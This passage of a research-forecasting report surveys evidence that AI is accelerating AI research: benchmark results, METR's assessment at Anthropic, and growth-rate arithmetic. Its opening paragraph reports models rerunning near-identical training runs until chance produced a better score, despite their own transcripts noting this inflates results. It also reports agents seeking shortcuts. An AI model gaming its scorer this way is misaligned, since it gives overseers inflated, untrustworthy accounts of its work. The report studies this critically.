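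The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the published method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training and leaving out improvements from repeated runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, although their transcripts include statements that this would inflate the results. As in the experiments on over-optimisation, the search was finding flaws in its own scorer, and people had to check the work before anyone could safely build on it.

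Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training also failed to match it, so having the idea was not enough. But the experiment covered only one innovation and tested individual models without human help. A research team could get useful help from a model that cannot complete the whole project.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results from a wider range of work. In each of 45 tasks, an agent has up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, to improve a working baseline. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a theoretical best that the agent closes on a hidden test. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 71% of the gap to 100%.

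The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, had closed 24.9%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Agents made more progress on infrastructure and on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. They often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. The scores somewhat understate their ability, because the theoretical best is not always attainable and 12 hours may be too short for some pretraining ideas to show a benefit. Even so, these results suggest that agents could improve the search-and-distil loop before they can improve the base model it starts from.

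Agents look stronger when the test isolates the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it decide what to try, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's "taste". Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 times the expert baseline on eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

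Here too, the same experiments can support different forecasts, depending on the measure. Measured as a compute multiplier, taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the final score, it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

The strongest evidence of a change in the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to study internal data and interview staff. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.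 METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which counts against Todd's explanation for a longer trend.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would soon stop it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

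Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. In a simple model from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, effective compute is the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the savings from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to provide all the acceleration. With the growth factors from Fogelson and colleagues, the required increase in their growth rate is

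$$\frac{2\log 11.4-\log 4.08}{\log 2.8}\approx3.4.$$

Cotra's own estimate of the acceleration is 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about its size and AI's share of it. Finding multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute follows its earlier trend, labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration, or about 4 to 9 times. The requirement grows as easy ideas run out, and Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times today. Anthropic staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, although people often misjudge their own productivity.

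If such an acceleration applied to the loop and lasted, doubling the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute would halve the waiting times in the last column of the dates table. At an exponent of 0.55, 10-to-1 odds would come after about 10 months instead of 21. Cotra argues that the effect could also compound, since better models would speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. That would require productivity gains to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new methods. METR's data show an acceleration at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers, but they cover only one year, which is too short to tell whether each round of improvement is making the next one larger.
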